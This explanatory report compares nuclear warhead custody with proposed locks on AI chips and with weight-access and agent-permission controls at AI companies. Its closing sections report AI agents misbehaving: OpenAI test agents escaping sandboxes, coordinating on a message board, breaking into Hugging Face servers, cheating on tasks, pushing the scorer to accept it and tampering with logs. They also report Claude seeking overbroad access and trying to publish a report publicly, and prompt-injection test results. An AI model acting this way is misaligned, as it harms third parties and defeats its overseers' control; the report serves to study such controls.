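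To arm a missile in a crisis, a specialized unit at the regional base would release the warhead, and a logistics regiment would probably carry it to the missile brigade. At the new silo fields, the brigade's own personnel would probably fit the warhead to the missile, while other brigades would have it fitted at the base.

Analysts describe six stages of alert. In the first three, the forces go from day-to-day to maximum readiness. In the fourth, designated base commanders receive authority to launch, but only once a formal order arrives. In the fifth, a preparatory order sets the timing, and the sixth is the launch order. The commission decides separately whether to raise readiness and whether to launch, and it can stop between the two decisions.

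In a report to a treaty conference in April 2026, China confirmed that its forces keep a "moderate level of alert" and that the commission orders any increase. It did not say where the warheads are. Outsiders infer this from satellite images, Chinese military writings and statements by American officials, which may lean towards the worst case. Kristensen and colleagues have more confidence in their figures for China than in those for India or Pakistan, but they warn that analysts often repeat one another's estimates. Similarly, the agreement between the SIPRI chapter and the Notebook is not independent confirmation, because Kristensen and Korda wrote both, the Notebook with two colleagues.

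### Warheads on missiles

Specialists call a warhead "mated" once technicians have fitted it to its missile. China and India both seem to be moving towards keeping some warheads mated in peacetime, although the evidence is thin.

Kristensen and Korda estimate that China may have had up to 34 warheads with operational forces in January 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *Chinese Nuclear Weapons, 2025*, published ten months earlier, gave a figure of perhaps 24. Both estimates are very uncertain. The newer one is based partly on the Pentagon's 2024 report on China, which indicated that a few mobile missile units might carry warheads during exercises. It also relies on private remarks by American officials that a Chinese submarine on patrol may be nuclear-armed.

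The Pentagon's 2025 report added that China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields, which have 320 silos in total. Kristensen and colleagues searched commercial satellite images and found no widespread loading, though the satellites could have missed it. A loaded silo may also contain a missile with no warhead. But Kristensen and colleagues can't reproduce the Pentagon's count of more than 600 Chinese warheads without assigning up to 160 to the new silos. China has therefore probably built warheads for these missiles, though it may store the warheads separately.

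President Xi Jinping has purged senior officers, including leaders of the missile force. This is one reason to doubt that China has handed over many warheads, because a leader who suspects his generals of corruption has a good reason to keep warheads out of their custody.

The Federation of American Scientists (2024) reported that India seemed to be "pre-mating" some warheads with missiles. The main evidence is that newer Indian missiles travel in canisters, sealed tubes that protect a missile and also serve as its launcher. Fitting a warhead later would mean opening the tube, so a canister makes more sense if the warhead is already inside. This is an inference, because India could leave the warheads out of some canisters or accept the delay of opening them.

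Warheads are harder to store separately from missiles on submarines, since a crew on patrol can't go back for them. Kristensen and Korda think India may have begun putting a small number of warheads on one submarine for occasional patrols. The Wire's *India deploys 12 nuclear warheads mounted on missiles during peacetime* gives SIPRI's figure as 12. India's first missile submarine can carry 12 short-range missiles, so the figure may reflect the submarine's capacity rather than direct evidence of what it was carrying.

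India reportedly commissioned its third missile submarine, INS Aridhaman, on 3 April 2026, although the government has not announced it. The Arms Control Association's *India Commissions Third Ballistic Missile Submarine* (2026) calls three operational boats a crucial threshold for round-the-clock patrols. With three, a navy can try to keep one at sea while the others undergo repairs or train. If India does this with warheads mounted on the missiles, some of its warheads will always be outside the scientists' custody.

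### What each step removes

| Step towards readiness | Check it removes | What still prevents unauthorized use |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads move from a central store to a missile base | A long journey that others may notice | The unit that guards warheads at the base |
| Technicians mate the warheads with missiles | The need for a second organization to release them | Any coded locks, two-person procedures and the crew's loyalty |
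| Armed missiles go into sealed canisters | Assembly in the field, which others could see | The same controls on the launch crew |
| An armed submarine sails | Guards and commanders nearby who could step in | Controls on board, and a lock if it needs an outside code |
| Leaders plan to launch on warning | Time to find out whether an attack is real | The leaders' judgement in a few minutes |

A state can replace a lost check, as the United States did with coded locks. Kristensen and colleagues presume that China is working on ways to communicate with its submarines and to prevent their crews from launching without authorization. There is no public information on whether China has succeeded.

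Separation also limits the damage from an accidental launch. In March 2022 India mistakenly fired a cruise missile that flew 124 kilometres into Pakistan. Pakistani officials complained that India had not used the military hotline to warn them, and India made no public statement for two days. Pakistan reportedly suspended flights for almost six hours and put front-line bases on high alert. The missile was conventional, so the accident was not a failure of nuclear custody. But a nuclear missile launched by mistake without its warhead would not cause a nuclear explosion. With the warhead attached, preventing one would depend on the weapon's internal locks and safety devices.

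### Six warheads that nobody missed

Separate storage works only if people know which objects are warheads and where they are. The mistaken flight that discredited the Air Force's calculation about five checkers began on 29 August 2007, when airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded twelve cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber. The Air Force was retiring the missiles and sending them to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. All twelve should have had dummy warheads, but six had live ones.

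The missiles hung in two sets of six. Planners had swapped one set for another on the list, but the storage bunker crew used an old schedule and brought out a set that still had its warheads. The crews who towed and loaded the missiles missed the error, and the bomber's navigator inspected only the set without nuclear warheads. The aircraft stood overnight without the guard that nuclear weapons require, then flew south the next morning to Barksdale, where it stood for hours before a ground crew noticed the warheads. For about 36 hours, nobody had known that they were missing from storage.

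If an unauthorized movement had an invented 10% chance of being noticed each hour, it would go unnoticed for 36 hours only about 2% of the time. But that calculation assumes that somebody is looking. At Minot, each crew assumed the missiles were harmless because the previous crew had handed them over. The staff moved the weapons themselves as part of a job they had done many times before, so nobody had to deceive the guards or steal a code.

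Armed and disarmed missiles also shared a bunker and looked much alike. Keeping them in different buildings would have made it harder to take the wrong set. But storing warheads apart from missiles means moving them more often. Crews that regularly practise fitting real warheads have more chances to lose track of one than crews whose missiles stay untouched in silos. Practising with dummies reduces that risk, but crews could then confuse the dummies with real warheads.

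### The price of delay

A force that stores its warheads apart from its missiles can retaliate only if warheads, missiles and a route between them all survive. Suppose one store serves twelve launchers, and an attack has an independent 50% chance of destroying the store and each launcher. If the missiles already carry their warheads, the chance that the force cannot retaliate is 0.5<sup>12</sup>, or about 1 in 4,000. If the warheads are still in the store, the chance is just over 50%.

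If the warheads are spread across six such stores, each serving its own launchers, the chance that none of the six units can retaliate falls to about 1.6%, assuming the attacks on them succeed or fail independently. China has six operational missile bases, each with its own storage, as well as the central store and launchers in tunnels across a large mountainous area. Kristensen and colleagues argue that no attacker could be sure of destroying everything. They also expect any nuclear attack on China to follow a period of rising tension, which would leave time to mate the warheads to the missiles.

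That argument is weaker for a smaller country with an enemy next door. Wellerstein treats the fear of having to "use it or lose it" as a serious argument for fast decisions, particularly for rivals such as India and Pakistan. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear missions. Both governments kept the fighting conventional, but a Pakistani commander who had watched those strikes might want to move his warheads out of storage early in the next crisis. Because such a move is hard to hide, India could see it and mistake it for preparations to attack.

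China may soon have to choose between storing warheads apart from its missiles and being able to launch quickly. The Pentagon believes that China's silos, early-warning satellites and exercises point to a plan to launch on warning. Kristensen and colleagues think China could have all of these and still keep its present strategy. If China does adopt launch on warning, it will have to keep warheads on at least some of its silo missiles in peacetime, because a missile whose warhead is still stored in a mountain could not launch in the half-hour or so before an attack lands.

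## Shared locks on AI chips

A shared lock on an AI chip would keep the chip from working, or from running certain jobs, until one or more outside parties approved. Training and running the most capable AI models takes thousands of specialized chips, which only a few companies can make. The chips are therefore easier to control than the models, which are files that anyone with access can copy.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) suggests dividing the "start switch" for risky training runs among several parties, and cites the permissive action links (PALs) used on nuclear weapons as a precedent. The paper calls the idea speculative and says that only extreme scenarios might justify it.

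### Several signatures for one job

The proposal relies on digital signatures, which a signer makes with its private key and anyone can check with the matching public key. In outline, approval by several signatures would work like this:

1. The manufacturer builds the public keys of the approving parties into the chip. They might be a regulator, an independent auditor and an international body.
2. A developer describes the job it wants to run and computes a digital fingerprint of it, a short number that changes if anyone alters the program.
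3. Each party reviews the description and, if it agrees, signs the fingerprint.
4. The chip checks the signatures and confirms that the job has the approved fingerprint.
5. If a signature is missing or wrong, the chip refuses to start.

A PAL code works for anyone who enters it, but a signature approves only one job, so a thief who intercepts a signature can't use it to run a different job. The chip also holds no secret that could unlock it, as Bellovin's rule for coded locks requires.

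Sastry and colleagues describe permissive action links (PALs) as requiring several authorized people, but a PAL only requires the right code. Except in the early locks, whose combinations were split between people, the two-person requirement comes from procedure. Approval by several signatures is closer to the votes of Minuteman launch crews than to a PAL. But the crews only authenticate a decision the president has already made, whereas the signatories would make the decision themselves.

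Sastry and colleagues warn that shared control could concentrate power as well as spread it. It would prevent a developer from starting a dangerous run alone, but it would also let any party with a veto block a useful one. In a hypothetical case, seven governments share control, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing or failing to answer for reasons unrelated to safety. If all seven must sign, 30% of harmless jobs are blocked. If any five signatures are enough, about 0.4% are blocked. Governments often act together, though, and three allies could block every job under the five-of-seven rule.

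Signatories also need to know what they are approving, but a developer may not want to show its methods to a regulator, let alone a rival government. Cryptographic proofs might let the developer confirm some facts about a run without revealing the rest, though this needs more research.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares the scheme to the two-person rule and states, "No prototype exists." Nobody has settled how to choose the signatories, how to manage their keys, or what the chip should do when one of them doesn't reply.

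### Offline licensing

Offline licensing permits a chip to do a limited amount of work. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until its owner supplies a new licence from a regulator. The owner can load the licence by hand, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simple version. Each licence is for one chip, has a serial number and allows a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor. The chip accepts a licence only if it has the regulator's valid signature, is for that chip, and has a higher serial number than the last licence the chip used. Petrie's sample licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which would last just under eight days at an assumed 1.5 billion cycles a second.

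The signature proves that the regulator has permitted a particular chip to run, but it doesn't cover what the chip runs. Either one regulator holds the signing key, or several regulators each hold one and some fraction of them, such as two-thirds, must sign. The manufacturer holds a separate key for signing the firmware, the built-in software that enforces the licence. Anyone who obtained that key could install firmware that ignores licences, so dividing the regulator's power among several governments would not protect against a dishonest employee at the manufacturer.

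When a licence lapses, Petrie's chip stops computing entirely. Ansari describes a version from RAND, an American research institute, in which the chip drops to 1% of its normal performance. If someone interferes with the meter, the chip could detect a mismatch between its clocks and cancel the remaining allowance. The firmware version offers little protection against someone who alters the hardware.

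Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months to develop and a sturdier version six. But O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, found that research on licensing for AI chips was still at an early stage. The closest product they mention is Intel On Demand, which sells licences that unlock certain chip features. It shows that licensing can work commercially, but a customer who cheats Intel gains much less than a government that gets around an export ban.

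### A guard beside the chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would add a second processor beside the AI chip and seal both in a tamper-resistant enclosure. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls this second processor a "guarantee processor". Everything going into or out of the AI chip would pass through it. It could, for example, measure how much computation went into a model and sign a report of the total without revealing the model. It could also enforce rules, such as blocking a large training run unless several governments had approved it.

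Each device would sign its reports with its own private key. The rules would depend on a separate set of keys, used to sign the guarantee processor's firmware. The chip's owner alone or a group of states could hold these keys. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early outline of the idea, suggested that several parties should sign each renewal.

The guarantee processor might need new firmware every three months, for instance, and would block the chip if none arrived. This would prevent an owner from keeping old rules forever. But if the states could not agree on the next version, the processor might block chips that none of them wanted to block.

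If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secrets, including the key that signs its reports, so nobody can use that key to sign false ones. It could also blow tiny fuses that ruin the AI chip, much as a weapon's active protection destroys critical parts. Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that an attacker can't trigger it remotely.

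Nobody has built a complete flexHEG. Its designers are confident that some version is feasible but think strong physical security could take several years. Early versions might rely on ordinary locks, seals and cameras around the servers.

### Thousands of small locks

A single guarantee processor gives attackers one obvious target. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) instead proposes spreading thousands of "security blocks" across the chip, each controlling a small but essential part of its circuitry.

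Each block generates a random number and sends it out of the chip. An authorizer signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuitry. A valid licence adds to the block's allowance, which falls with every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on, so a thief who unplugs a chip needs new licences to use it again. Petrie chose a lock that shuts by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in a hidden, shielded building.

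Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. A thief would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them, then repeat this on each chip. Some blocks could also detect attempts to disrupt their checks and reset their allowance to zero.

This redundancy also gives the chip more ways to fail. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of the 10,000 blocks has a one-in-a-million chance each year of locking by mistake. About 1% of chips would develop such a fault each year, or roughly 1,000 in a data centre with 100,000 chips. Petrie acknowledges flawed blocks could stop legitimate work but thinks the industry's usual methods for avoiding design faults can reduce the risk.

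The authorizer's private key is the larger weakness. Anyone who steals it can license any chip that accepts its signatures, and the matching public key can't be replaced after manufacture because it is part of the chip's circuitry. Custodians of nuclear weapons have been able to change a leaked code since the category B lock. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several parties to sign. Destroying every copy of the private key would be just as serious, because it would permanently disable the chips. Backups reduce that danger but give thieves more places to look, which is the problem Cotter described with PAL codes.

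The embedded off-switch still exists only as a design. It can't be added to a finished chip, so manufacturers would have to include it in a future generation.

### A lock that has to stay open

A nuclear weapon can stay locked for its whole life without harming anyone, but AI chips must run day and night to justify their cost. The "always" half of the always/never dilemma, the requirement that authorized use always work, therefore applies every day. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips, each with a thousand blocks that need two licences a day, for a total of two billion licences a day.

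Longer licences would make an interruption less damaging but would also slow down a deliberate halt. Suppose each chip renews only when its licence runs out, and that renewals are spread evenly over time:

| Length of licence | Chips stopped by a one-day outage at the licensing office | Time for a deliberate halt to reach every chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | All | 1 day |
| 7 days | 14% | 7 days |
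| 30 days | 3% | 30 days |
| 90 days | 1% | 90 days |

Spare licences would protect owners from outages, but owners could also use the spares to keep working through a halt. Petrie's 2024 paper suggests regulators could ask for proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more.

Some supporters want the power to stop chips on a large scale. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents licensing as a "pause button" that governments could press after the chips are in use. But Sastry and colleagues warn that criminals or even a misaligned AI system might use a remote shutdown to disable computing infrastructure, which could cause large financial losses and in some cases endanger people.

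A complete shutdown would also stop unrelated work on the same machines. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) calls shutdown too drastic for many threats and proposes slowing chips by degrees. That would make a false alarm less disruptive, though a slowed chip could still finish a dangerous job given enough time.

### Locks in the hands of the people they restrain

American troops guard the nuclear bombs in Europe, so a thief would have to get past them before he could try to defeat the lock. The buyer of an AI chip has the chip in hand, often for years, and may be the person the lock is meant to stop. Chip locks therefore have to meet, from the outset, the hardest of the four objectives Wiesner gave Kennedy, which was to keep a device unusable after a foreign power had seized it.

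Petrie mainly designs against a secret billion-dollar project trying to unlock more than 10,000 chips, and treats a government working openly as a more ambitious case. This is a lower standard than a nuclear lock has to meet, which is reasonable because a handful of unlocked chips can't train a leading model, while a single stolen bomb can destroy a city.

Deciding what to block is also harder with a chip lock than with a PAL. Arming a nuclear weapon is always dangerous, so a PAL can block it without any information about the target. But the same AI chip can run a drug-discovery model or help plan a cyberattack, and a licence that counts clock cycles can't distinguish between the two.

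A flexHEG could distinguish jobs by their size or by the program they run, but not by their purpose. For example, Petrie and colleagues note that searching software for weaknesses takes the same computation whether the user plans to repair them or exploit them. *Resourced Authority* (2026) leaves that judgement to people and institutions outside the chip, and notes that whoever holds the licence-signing key is in effect the governing authority. Other countries' main objection is to the key holder's power. Ansari expects many states to reject any scheme that lets one government switch off their computers, and says nobody has worked out in detail how to share that power.

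Chips already in use are another gap. Petrie's firmware might reach some of them through an update, but *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that a significant share of the world's computing power will remain outside any such system for a long transition. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop secure metering, which would then take another four years to spread widely. If the firms started at the end of 2026, metering would be widespread by mid-2032 at the earliest. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes monitoring existing chips with external equipment. This avoids the wait for new chips, but it requires guards and inspectors at the data centre.

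### "Kill switches" and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has summed up its position as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A mechanism that lets an approved party disable a chip might also give a hacker access, and foreign customers may avoid chips that the US government could turn off.

Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a former congressman, compares new chip rules to the satellite export controls he voted for in 1998, which encouraged foreign firms to build satellites without American parts. He adds that Huawei, a Chinese rival, shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. The satellite example is a fair warning, but Huawei's growth is weaker evidence because it happened under limits on sales, before any law required locks or trackers.

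The Chip Security Act, the main American bill on the subject, is mostly about location. The version published by the Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga (*Chip Security Act*, 2025) would have required location checks on exported AI chips within 180 days. A server at a known location sends the chip a message and times its signed reply. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds later, the chip is at most about 1,500 km away, because no signal travels faster than light. But this holds only if the chip's private key is still inside it. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an owner who extracted the key could use it in another machine near the server, much as a stranger with the president's card could read out its code.

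Supporters and critics of the Chip Security Act disagree about whether it would lead to a kill switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes a clause saying that the bill doesn't require any mechanism that would hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* replies that the bill would also order officials to assess whether such mechanisms are needed. Both can be right, since a law can order officials to study kill switches without requiring chips to have them.

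Later drafts gave companies more choice. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a proposed replacement text, would have accepted regular audits or certified inventories instead of electronic checks. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, in a version requiring neither location tracking nor remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

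By November the Senate had added the bill to its version of the annual defence legislation, The Korea Times reported in *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December congressional leaders agreed to keep it in the final package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad, but Congress had not yet passed the package.

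Nvidia acted first, announcing on 30 November 2026 that companies outside the United States that rent out AI computing must install its Fleet Intelligence software, which had been voluntary for most customers. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that, by Nvidia's count, the software already covered more than 100,000 chips. The software reports where chips are but can't disable them. Jacobs describes this limit as a deliberate answer to fears of a kill switch in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*.

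This makes it an inventory system, and the missing warheads at Minot showed why inventories matter. But a chip's location doesn't show who is using it, because a customer in one country can rent computing power in another. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that separate Commerce Department rules on remote access took effect on 19 November.

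## Two-person approval and agent permissions at AI companies

AI companies already use some controls that resemble nuclear ones. They require two people to approve access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and they limit what an AI agent may do without human approval. Unlike most chip locks, which are still designs, these controls are in daily use, so there is some evidence of how well they work. Approval seems to work better when requests are rare and come with reasons, but it works badly when one person has to judge hundreds of small requests. In 2026, some agents bypassed the controls altogether.

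### Two people for the weights

Anthropic tightened its security when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Under its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs access to the model weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The access then expires automatically. The second person can use the stated reason to judge whether the access is justified, but an Emergency Action Message gives a missile crew no such reason to assess.

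The rule makes it less likely that an attacker who has taken over one employee's account will reach the weights. Anthropic's standard does not cover "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who already have access to the systems that process the weights or who can request it. A military two-person rule is mainly meant to stop such people. The second approval presumably makes theft harder for them too, but Anthropic does not promise to stop them. The standard also excludes governments that target the company specifically.

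OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists "multi-party approval" among the controls on unreleased weights, along with encryption and detailed logs. The entry does not specify how many people must approve. OpenAI and Anthropic are both describing their own security here.

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) set out five levels of security, based partly on interviews with security experts and AI company staff. The third level is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. It includes these limits:

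- At most 100 people can run their own code on the weights, with a cap on how much data they can take out.
- At most 50 people can work with the weights directly, on an isolated network.
- At most 20 people can make copies, and each full copy needs several approvals, including one from a senior executive.
- At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code.

The last rule protects the others, because anyone who can rewrite the software that checks for a second approval can remove the check. The experts disagreed about limiting how many people have access. Some wanted to cut the number to a few dozen at most, and others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

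The cap on outgoing data uses the size of the weights as a defence. With RAND's example figures of a terabyte of weights and a monthly allowance of one gigabyte per researcher, a lone thief would need 1,000 months, or about 83 years. RAND warns that a compressed or partial copy may be good enough, and advises designers to assume that the useful part is a tenth of the full size or less. At a tenth, a lone thief would need a little over eight years, and 50 researchers who pooled their allowances would need two months. Like a coded lock, the cap delays a thief, and somebody has to notice the theft before it is complete. Anthropic has introduced similar limits, which it called preliminary in 2025.

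RAND's fifth security level is meant to withstand the most determined attacks by the most capable states, and RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach it. The level puts secrecy ahead of availability. For example, it forbids any backup method of recovering a lost encryption key, which makes theft harder but could lock the owner out permanently. This is the always/never dilemma again, and it is awkward for a company whose customers expect the model to be available at all times. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, is a more detailed proposal for this level.

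### Why a stolen copy has no lock

A stolen nuclear weapon with a working permissive action link (PAL) still carries its lock, and the code stays with its custodians, but a stolen, usable copy of a model's weights has no lock. The company's user accounts, filters and monitoring run on its own computers, so they do not affect a copy running elsewhere. According to RAND, the thief needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which he might be able to work out from the weights. The model may still refuse some requests because of its training, but Anthropic thinks a little further training would probably remove such safeguards.

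The theft of a model is also easier to miss, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. A missing warhead leaves an empty place in the bunker, although nobody at Minot noticed one for 36 hours. The thief can also make more copies, so nobody can recall a leaked model the way custodians can change a leaked PAL code. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time.

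Encrypted weights are more like a locked warhead, because a thief also needs the key. But a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model. The experts RAND consulted strongly favoured confidential computing, in which special hardware protects data even while a program is using it, but the technology was not ready for this purpose in mid-2024. Locking the chips might also stop a thief who could not find unlocked ones.

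AI companies therefore have to rely almost entirely on custody for the protection that guards and locks together provide in the nuclear case. Custody also protects only part of what a rival might want. According to a later RAND report, a company can gather its weights in a few secure places, but the know-how behind them is spread across documents, code and people's heads.

### What an agent may do

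Few employees need to copy a model's weights, but an AI agent may take hundreds of actions in an afternoon. Its developer or user therefore sets the agent's scope, meaning the files and tools it may use and the actions it may take, and decides which actions need a person's approval.

In March 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, required users by default to approve every command and file change, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Users could also turn off the approval requests or run Claude Code in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits the damage the agent can do.

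In August, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for individual and team subscribers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes roughly this procedure:

1. The permission rules set by the user or employer apply first, except for rules so broad that they would allow almost any command.
2. An automated classifier checks the agent's other actions. It looks for those that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems.
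3. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries a safer way or asks the user.
4. If the agent makes no progress after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again.

The classifier is also meant never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. To take one of these actions, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

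The fallback to manual approval resembles the limited-try lockout on a nuclear weapon, though it refers the decision to a person instead of disabling anything. The agent's freedom to try another way has no equivalent in a PAL and carries some risk. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but the classifier stopped that attempt as well.

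### Whose authority an agent carries

Other computer systems usually identify an agent by a credential, such as a password or digital token, which may belong to the person the agent works for. The credential authenticates the request but cannot show that the person wanted this particular action.

In another of Anthropic's internal cases, somebody asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. A system that checked only the credential might have accepted this, but the classifier compared the action with the request and caught the mismatch.

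Companies could narrow the gap by giving each agent its own short-lived credential, limited to one task and linked to the person who assigned it. Logs would show which agent did what for whom, and administrators could cut off one agent without stopping the others. RAND's lowest security level already forbids employees to share accounts. OpenAI gave many of its research agents one shared credential for an internal software service, and that credential later helped them do things nobody had authorized.

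An agent can also mistake a stranger's words for its user's. In a prompt injection attack, somebody hides instructions in a web page or file for the agent to follow. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to test 72 such scenarios, running each ten times. None of the attacks worked on three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its own automatic reviewer. Only 0.09% worked on the Claude models without auto mode, so most of the protection came from the models and not the classifier. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer, which may change its result.

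### How carefully people review requests

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. That does not prove carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless. So Anthropic paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, who did coding work in a test environment. They knew that somebody was evaluating them but not what the study measured. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it did no harm, because the command never ran.)

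The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. The classifier, given the same commands, blocked 89%. The published totals also show how often the two agreed:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both the tester and the classifier to approve would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%), barely more than the classifier alone (89.0%). If the two had made their mistakes independently, the combined figure would have been about 90.5%, so the testers tended to miss the same commands as the classifier.

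Review also got worse with repetition. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Adding a second reviewer would not help much at that point, because two independent people who each catch 5% of dangerous commands would together catch just under 10%.

Anthropic sells the product that did well in this experiment. The testers were also not protecting their own work, so they may have been less careful than real users. Still, the gap is large enough to be hard to dismiss. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

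People are more likely to say no when the decision is bigger. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude shows them before starting work, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections probably concern taste rather than danger, but they show that users are reading the plans. A request for model weights, which is rare and comes with a reason, is more like a plan than like one of dozens of routine commands. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who reviews selectively in this way, letting auto mode handle all his coding but checking each step himself when Claude comments on a colleague's code.

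Too many requests also drive people to avoid the control altogether, as Feaver's "paradox of control" predicts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks off, and 62% of users have bypassed the checks or told Claude to stop asking about commands.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, so it had turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its products. It relied on sandboxes to keep the agents off the internet.

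The trouble began about two months earlier. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 gives this sequence:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent whose task needed files it could not reach tried, unsuccessfully, to get onto the internet. |
| 12–13 May | Agents began leaving notes for one another on a shared internal service, which became a message board. |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw some of the unauthorized activity. |
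| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator control of the shared service. A monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call advised that the test need not stop. |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the known flaws and resumed testing. |
| 8 July | Agents got out again through a different flaw. |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, ran code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories. |
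| 19–20 July | OpenAI noticed suspicious activity, connected it with the break-in and told Hugging Face. |

The agents started the message board using a working credential that OpenAI had given them for the service. At Hugging Face, they used credentials that real users had accidentally left exposed online. The credentials were all genuine, but none gave the agents permission for what they did.

OpenAI found no malicious purpose; the agents were searching for material that would help them pass the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent he had studied "wasn't trying to break things", though the lack of malice does little to reassure the owner of the servers.

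*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices for METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. Greenblatt (2026) summarized the findings. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes took part between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on every task in the test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the cheating, and they also tried to tamper with logs.

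When the alarm went off in June, people saw it and traced it to the right test, but they let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several such signs, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have prompted an earlier response.

### A warhead does not look for a way out

The designers of nuclear locks worried about thieves, saboteurs and disloyal officers, but never had to worry about the weapon itself. An AI agent may test the controls placed on it, leave notes for other agents, or try a different route after a failure, because its developers have trained it to keep working on hard problems.

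Running many agents makes this worse. In a hypothetical case where each of 1,200 agents has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of escaping its sandbox, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.999<sup>1200</sup>, or about 70%. If the agents can share what they learn, one escape may be enough for all of them to get out, even if each has its own sandbox.

At least one agent judged that another's activity was malicious and declined to join in, but the others didn't need its approval, so its refusal did not stop them. By contrast, a Minuteman crew that refuses to turn its keys withholds a vote that the launch may need.

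A company can also decide not to release a model it considers too dangerous. OpenAI's governance framework rules out deployment if the remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, unless further safeguards reduce them enough. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, company leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. Because the leaders can overrule the group, this is closer to a president consulting his advisers than to a two-person rule.

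A decision about release also comes too late for some dangers. The model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development, but only for models that reach its highest risk level.

### What the companies changed

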